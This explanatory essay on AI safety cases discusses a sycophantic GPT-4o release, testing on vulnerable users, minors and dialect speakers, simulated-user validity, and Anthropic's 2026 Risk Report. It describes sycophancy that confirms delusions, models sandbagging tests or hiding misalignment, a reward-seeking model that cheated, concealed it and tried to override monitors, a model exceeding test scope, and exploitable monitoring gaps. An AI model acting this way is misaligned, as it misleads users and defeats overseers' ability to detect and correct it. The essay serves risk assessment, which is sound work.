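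The trial measured whether people liked the model rather than whether it was good for them, so reweighting would not have prevented the problem with this release. Someone whose delusion the model has just confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up. The average can also hide harm to a small group. If seven users in 10,000 are in a fragile state, a trial of that size could show a clear rise in satisfaction while the new version seriously harms all seven.

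OpenAI also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit all 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context".

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release. People who volunteer to test unfinished software are probably more confident with it than the average user, so applying a good result from them to other users would need the same care as generalising from any one population to another.

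### People in mental distress

Six months later, OpenAI estimated the size of one such group in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). By its estimates, about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one category. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that April, so 0.07% would have been about 350,000 people.

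A random sample of conversations provides little evidence about small groups of users. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a million randomly chosen messages would include about 100 such messages. Even if the model handled all 100 well, its failure rate with this group could still be up to 3% under the 3/*n* rule.

OpenAI therefore also tests on difficult cases, chosen because they are likely to produce a bad answer. These tests give far more information per conversation, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The size of an improvement may not carry over either. The table compares an update to GPT-5 with the August 2025 version, counting any answer that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines as a failure.

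| Subject | Failures on difficult tests | Fall on difficult tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

On two of the three subjects, the tests showed a larger improvement than OpenAI saw in real use. The estimates for real use are uncertain because software that looks for such rare conversations raises many false alarms. Even the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

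Developers' safety cases have mostly dealt with catastrophes, and Anthropic set aside its own findings on delusional users as irrelevant to sabotage. Evidence on vulnerable people appears in system cards instead. Anthropic runs separate tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. For suicide and self-harm, it writes artificial messages that are clearly dangerous, clearly harmless or ambiguous, and gives them to the model without the usual system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies.

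Results do not improve with every model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and could improve in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai. In July it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on users' wellbeing and child safety. In September the results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed, and Anthropic again found that the system prompt on claude.ai helped. But a teenager who talks to the same model through another company's app gets that company's system prompt instead, so good results on claude.ai are weak evidence about the app.

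### Minors

OpenAI has dedicated tests for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model does better than its predecessor in all six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Many of the test cases come from real use. OpenAI says the cases are too difficult for the scores to indicate how often bad answers occur in typical use.

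OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, but in deployment they apply only to users the system knows or predicts to be under 18. A safety claim about minors therefore also needs evidence on how many minors the system recognises as under 18. Suppose the model answers 1% of difficult requests badly with the protections and 5% without them. If the system fails to recognise one teenager in five, the rate of bad answers to teenagers is 1.8%, nearly double the test result.

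### Speakers of other dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numbers on language. In the study, people acted as customers of an online shop and sought help from an AI agent running on GPT-4o. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English, and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The gap was still significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over it was nearly 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke the vernacular. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43% and 46%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

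Everyone in the study wrote in English, so it can't show how well an agent would serve someone writing in Yoruba or Kannada. It also measured success at errands, not safety. But it does show how much an average can hide, because the overall success rate for Americans, 45.2%, describes neither dialect group well. A developer could reweight the results for a different mix of customers only if they had recorded dialect.

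### How closely simulated users match real ones

Developers can't recruit a thousand people in crisis to test how a model responds to them. Medical schools face a similar problem and hire actors to play patients, so that students can practise without putting anyone at risk. Actors are expensive, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes AI-generated patients as a cheaper alternative that can repeat the same case as often as needed. These simulated patients still invent details and drift out of character. AI testing similarly uses one model to play the user and talk to the model being tested. This lets a developer simulate thousands of conversations with kinds of people who have not yet used its product.

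Some comparisons of simulated users with real people are encouraging. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), researchers had AI agents imitate specific people who had used a shopping assistant. The agents closely matched those people on whether they completed the task, what they decided to buy and how long they talked, but captured much less of their feelings and criticisms.

Larger studies found that simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks, using the same agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. When GPT-4o played the user, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message in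 1% of turns, compared with 29%. Simulated users also tended to give all the relevant information at once and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake.

This affects the test result. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest success rate would have expected 22% of tasks to fail, but 36% failed with people. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by telling a simulator to behave more as people had in the study, but its score for overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

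The simulated results were too low for some tasks and too high for others. Seshadri and colleagues grouped their tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user. With real American users, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the gap on the first group of tasks may be chance, since five simulated runs are too few to establish that the agent always fails a task. The simulated results were also off by an average of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The simulator was least accurate for the American group that the agent served worst, which is where a developer most needs a good forecast.

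The most worrying mismatch concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of an illness and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

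| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% |
| Simulated person using a model | 60.7% |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% |

People who used a model did worse on this question than the control group. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

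Simulated users lost some of this information too, so testing with them predicted people's results better than testing the model alone. But their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to people's scores, so they could not predict which illnesses would cause trouble. Newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, but only another trial with people would show whether that closes the gap.

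Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. This is sensible for common failures, but the human check is too small for rare ones, because the failure rate could still be 3% after 100 sessions without a failure. These studies also used ordinary adults running errands or imagining an illness, so a developer that simulates a frightened fifteen-year-old would need a separate comparison, perhaps with clinicians who treat such patients, before relying on a pass. If the simulation shows a failure, the developer can investigate and fix it before making that comparison, without knowing how common the failure will be.

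### Opening access group by group

In a staged release, a stage defined only by its total number of users can include too few people from the groups that matter. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a stage would need about 1.4 million users to include 1,000 such people.

A developer can instead open access to one group at a time and monitor each separately. The payments company could start with 20 shopkeepers and have an engineer check every change, then admit 200 more if the first group has no serious trouble. It could also pay speakers of a particular dialect to take part early, as Seshadri and colleagues did. For children and people in crisis, a developer has to test with simulated users and role-playing clinicians first, then monitor closely once real users arrive.

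Developers can also permanently limit a model to a small group of users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic offers in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos therefore needs to cover only approved organisations, as long as they keep other people from using their access.

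## Whether several imperfect arguments add up to a strong one

Developers seldom base a safety claim on one argument. Evidence from earlier models may not apply to a more capable one, an account of training may leave out an important cause of the model's behaviour, and test results may mislead if the model recognises the tests. Because these weaknesses differ, a developer can hope that where one argument fails, another will hold. Aircraft designers fit several hydraulic systems for the same reason. This redundancy works unless a single event, such as an engine breaking apart, can disable all of them.

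In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic sets out how its arguments fit together, so readers can check which ones depend on the same assumption. The report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

### What a shared assumption costs

Suppose two checks would each pass 10% of models that have harmful goals. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, such a model gets past both 1% of the time. Now suppose both checks also rely on an assumption, such as that models cannot hide what they are doing. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and both checks fail whenever it is. The chance that both miss a harmful model is then

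0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. For *n* arguments that each miss a share *m* of cases, and a probability *s* that the shared assumption is false, the general formula is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ. Extra arguments shrink only the second term.

| Arguments, each missing 10% | Combined miss rate if unrelated | With a shared assumption that is 5% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
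| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5% |

A developer with two such arguments would gain little by finding two more. Investigating the assumption would help much more, because reducing doubt about it from 5% to 1% cuts the combined miss rate from 6% to 2%.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine that research. It could plant flaws in code or training data that would help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed inside Anthropic, and it could interfere with other AI developers or governments. Anthropic argues separately that these pathways cover enough of the danger (Claim 7) and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low (Claim 8).

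It divides the remaining risk by kind of misalignment, and treats each part as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm expected from it | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No specific claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
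| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Judged together with harm | Low overall (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls both the division and the product accounting identities, which are true by definition but don't make any of the quantities easier to measure. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the context could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or a test. Such a model could behave well in every assessment but badly during most of its deployment. This case would come under Claim 4, which Anthropic holds less confidently than Claim 3.

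Claim 1, which does not appear in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly undermine the checks Anthropic uses to assess and supervise them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

### Four supports for Claim 3

Four arguments support Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. All four resemble arguments from Anthropic's February report. For each, the table gives Anthropic's estimate of how unlikely the argument makes such misalignment, and how strong the argument would remain if Claim 1 were false.

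| Support | Anthropic's estimate | If the model can hide its behaviour well |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Experience with earlier models | Unlikely | Weaker, though earlier models may have been too clumsy to hide |
| 3.2 Attempts to build misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely | Partly holds |
| 3.3 The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Partly holds |
| 3.4 The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Mostly fails |

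The alignment assessment depends most directly on Claim 1, since a model that can hide its behaviour well could pass it. Experience with earlier models depends on a version of Claim 1 about those models, which were less capable and so probably worse at hiding. But if Mythos 5 can hide its goals and its predecessors could not, that difference makes their good behaviour weaker evidence about Mythos 5.

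The other two supports are more independent. Researchers who try to produce a misaligned model and find it difficult learn something about training, even if Mythos 5 can conceal misalignment. However, Anthropic also argues that the misaligned models it did produce were easy to catch, and this applies to Mythos 5 only if a misaligned Mythos 5 would be equally bad at hiding its misalignment. Anthropic says it has become less confident in this support since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

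For the training argument, Anthropic again had a Claude model score the training environments on how much they reward seeking power. These scores describe the environments, so they would hold even if the trained model were good at hiding its behaviour. Anthropic also argues that a model is very unlikely to misbehave in deployment without having shown similar behaviour in training, but this argument fails if the model can hide what it does during training.

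Anthropic combines two findings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely". Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the underlying arguments overlap. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%. Alone, an "unlikely" argument would lower this to 20%, dividing the odds by 4, and a "somewhat unlikely" one would lower it to 30%, dividing them by about 2.3. If the four arguments are unrelated, together they divide the odds by about 87 and leave a probability of 1.1%, which most people would call very unlikely. With a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false and all four arguments are worthless, the probability is 5.7%. If the two "somewhat unlikely" arguments don't depend on that assumption, it is about 2%.

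With these illustrative figures, combining the arguments works fairly well, mainly because of the two that look weakest on their own. A developer trying to strengthen Claim 3 would therefore gain more from better research on how training produces harmful goals than from more behavioural tests.

### Whether Claim 1 can carry the weight

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models are bad at each of the skills that hiding requires. They reason poorly without writing their reasoning down, and they struggle to keep a secret aim out of that writing. They are also bad at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only when it is safe. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests that produced this evidence and do badly on purpose. Anthropic's interpretability work reassures him somewhat.

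A model without harmful goals has no such reason to fake clumsiness, so the tests probably measure its ability fairly well. They are least reliable for the models the argument needs to rule out. The formula should therefore use the chance that Claim 1 is false for a model with harmful goals, which may be much higher than for a typical model. If 20% of harmful models could deceive the tests of covert skill, two further checks that relied on those tests and each missed 10% of the remaining harmful models would together miss about 21% of all harmful models, even if the checks were otherwise independent.

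An experiment in the August report shows how one trait could weaken two lines of evidence at once. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When it had reason to think about a grader, it tried harder to maximise its score, including in ways it had not practised. In situations with no grader, it still looked fairly well aligned. When the researchers described a coding test as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less. Such a model could do well in an assessment whose purpose it recognised and also leave a good record in ordinary use.

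The same experiment provides some support for Claim 1. When told that someone would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor, and the researchers could see these attempts. But they had built the model and knew what to look for, which Anthropic would not know if a model became misaligned by accident.

### Claims that need every step to hold

The argument for Claim 5 works only if every step holds, whereas the supports for Claim 3 can make up for one another. Anthropic argues that reversible harm from internal use would probably be prevented because a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors look, someone would notice at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the harm. If each of these four steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

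Anthropic's monitoring figures show how the middle steps could work. A monitor running on Opus 4.8 reads a quarter of the potentially harmful actions Claude takes in the most common coding tools. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's trials it also discarded most of the real attacks. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions it reads and the second stage keeps 40% of those. Together they would catch 9% of harmful actions, not counting any caught by Anthropic's other monitors. The chance of catching at least one would be 61% over ten independent attempts and 94% over thirty.

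These attempts are not independent if the model knows where the gaps in monitoring are. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of them. It could then make thirty attempts inside a gap and be no more likely to get caught than if it made one. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither mentioned the ones Anthropic was most worried about. That is reassuring if the models answered as well as they could, which again depends on Claim 1.

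Mowshowitz disagrees with Claim 6, that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be prevented. Such misalignment would have gone undetected, and whatever made detection fail would probably make prevention fail too. The objection is sound, but it makes a limited difference to the total. If Anthropic expected to prevent 60% of the harm and prevented none, this part of the risk would be two and a half times the estimate. An error in Claim 3 could matter far more. If Anthropic put the chance of pervasive misalignment at 0.1% and it was actually 5%, this part of the risk would be 50 times the estimate.

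### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

A developer can consistently accept every step of an argument and still assign a higher risk than the argument implies. Suppose the argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, and there is a 3% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100. The overall chance is then

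0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0004

or four in 10,000. Three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A surprising incident can raise the 3% without showing which step is at fault.

Mowshowitz thinks the risk is at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium". He points out that Anthropic could not have kept the total risk at "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also doubts that the ratings have strict definitions. Without strict definitions, readers can tell that Anthropic's concern has increased, but not whether the estimated risk has risen by 10% or by a factor of ten.

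Anthropic had not yet reviewed all the relevant evidence when it published the report. Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, affecting real people or organisations, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) did not appear until 23 October.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its case:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
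- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

Each of the first three could weaken several supports at once. A sudden change in ability, for example, would undermine the comparison with earlier models, the experiments on weaker misaligned models and the assumption that the new model is still bad at hiding. Mowshowitz complains that at several points Anthropic concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. The higher overall rating partly addresses this complaint, but Anthropic does not show how much each limitation contributed to the rating.

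### What METR could check

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had taken a similar position on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

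The October reviewers had much less to work with than METR had before. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

| METR's review | What METR could use |
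|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, other internal material, written answers and staff interviews |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report, other material and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| Automated research section, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

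The March entry comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, such as a conclusion stronger than its premises, but they can't find an alarming transcript that Anthropic's staff overlooked. Their agreement that the risk is low is therefore not fully independent evidence, because it relies on the facts Anthropic chose and summarised.

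With better access, METR disagreed more specifically in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automation.

Readers still had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have disagreed.

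### Judging confidence by removing doubts

Safety engineers have tried to make judgements about combined arguments less dependent on impressions. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method called eliminative argumentation, which they set out in a 2015 report. Instead of collecting reasons to believe a claim, the writer lists reasons to doubt it and tries to remove each one. They call these doubts "defeaters" and distinguish three kinds, illustrated here with the payments company's claim that its reviewers will catch most of the assistant's serious security holes:

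- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason the claim could be false. Reviewers might stop reading carefully after a few months.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The reviewers who caught 97 of 100 planted faults might have known which week to look for them.
- An **undercutting** defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is right. An AI's mistakes might be harder to see than a colleague's.

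The company could remove the first doubt by planting faults again in the fifth month, and the second by checking who knew about the exercise. Goodenough and colleagues would then write its confidence as 2|3, meaning it has eliminated two of three known doubts. This is not a probability of two-thirds. They borrow the idea from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who called such measures "Baconian" after Francis Bacon.

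The method makes shared assumptions easy to see, because the same doubt appears under several arguments. In Anthropic's case, "the model may be hiding this" would appear under every support for Claim 3. But a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and a writer who lists only doubts that are easy to remove can reach 3|3 without any real progress.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto*, first published by Bloomfield and Rushby in 2020, proposes a stricter standard. A safety case should be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers and reviewers have searched thoroughly for doubts and found none that would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the writers record them and show that the resulting risk is acceptable. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Writers then have to state any gap in the reasoning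 as a further premise, which reviewers can challenge.

In later work, they also ask whether evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Suppose a safe model has a 95% chance of passing an audit. If a harmful model hides badly and has only a 10% chance, a safe model is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If the harmful model hides well and has a 90% chance, that ratio falls to 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. A developer who reports the audit as strong evidence is therefore also claiming that harmful models hide badly. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would have to state that claim in the argument alongside the audit result.

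When the steps of an argument are deductive, we can calculate a minimum confidence in its conclusion. If the conclusion needs four premises and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, however the doubts are related. With 30 premises, even a 1% doubt about each could add up to 30%. Writers who state all their assumptions can therefore end up with a lower minimum than writers who leave most of them unstated.

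In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an example argument that an AI model cannot give people dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although working out the estimates could improve the case. They also proposed a way to decide which doubts to investigate first, and ways to explain the remaining uncertainty to executives.

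One way to make the estimates easier to reproduce is to adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. One adaptation uses language models in place of all the experts, which makes the process cheap and lets other people repeat it and inspect the reasons. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them can be little more evidence than one model's estimate. The panel can also agree closely on a number that nobody has compared with real outcomes.

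For a case like Anthropic's, a short list of the assumptions that affect several claims, with a range for each, would probably be more useful than a single overall percentage. Readers could then recalculate the risk using their own view of Claim 1. The 1.1%, 2% and 5.7% figures above are examples of this calculation.

### Motivated reasoning

These methods help little if the people applying them have already decided the system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has objected that asking a company to make a case for safety invites motivated reasoning. The company wants to release its model, and its staff know which conclusion would allow that.

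The 2009 report of the Nimrod inquiry describes this happening without any plan to deceive. People working on the safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the analysis largely as paperwork. Their trust in the track record also weakened the other evidence, because they did not look hard for hazards. BAE Systems, the main contractor, handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make the scale of this clear to its customer.

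Choosing which arguments to publish can mislead readers even if every argument is honest. Suppose a team can think of 20 independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of looking convincing when the system is unsafe. If the team chose four in advance, the chance that all four would wrongly look convincing is one in 10,000. If it tries all 20 and publishes the best four, the chance that at least four look convincing is about 13%. A trader who tests many strategies and reports only the best backtest has the same problem.

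Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic's case presented the best arguments the company could find. He had expected stronger ones, so reading them modestly lowered his confidence that the risk was low. A reader who sees a long list of supporting arguments should likewise compare their quality with what a well-funded company could produce if the claim were true.

#### Independent review

An outsider has less reason to want a particular answer, but can still review the work poorly. The Nimrod inquiry found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without first reading its reports. METR's reviews are much better. In them, METR has openly disagreed with Anthropic and has said what it could not see. Still, Anthropic decided how much METR could see and what it could publish, and a reviewer that depends on a company for future access has some reason to be gentle. Jurkovic and colleagues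 expect the terms to change now that Anthropic has announced a new arrangement for outside evaluators.

#### Recorded doubts

Writers can also publish the best case against their own conclusion. Anthropic's list of limitations does part of this, and the August report includes a review in which Claude questioned whether training had made the alignment assessment less trustworthy. OpenAI's September guidelines go further by requiring the training team to respond to dissent reports. Written doubts protect people only if they can change the decision, as the Nimrod's open hazards should have. A developer could state, next to each doubt, what finding would make it raise the risk rating or delay the release.

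#### Predictions made in advance

People find it hardest to reason towards a convenient answer when events will soon show whether they were right. Nobody can score a forecast that a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, but many of the claims that support it are easier to check. Before the next report, Anthropic could predict that its monitors will catch 90% of simulated attacks, then test them on ten attacks that outsiders have designed and its staff have not seen. If the prediction is right, there is only about a 1% chance that the monitors will catch six or fewer. A result that poor would be a good reason to lower confidence in every claim that relies on the monitors.

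A similar test could apply to the list of eight pathways. Mowshowitz argues that answering eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if Anthropic did not prepare specifically for those eight. Once the safety case is finished, outsiders could write new pathways and check how many the existing safeguards would block. If the safeguards blocked most of them, Claim 7 would have support that did not come from its writers.
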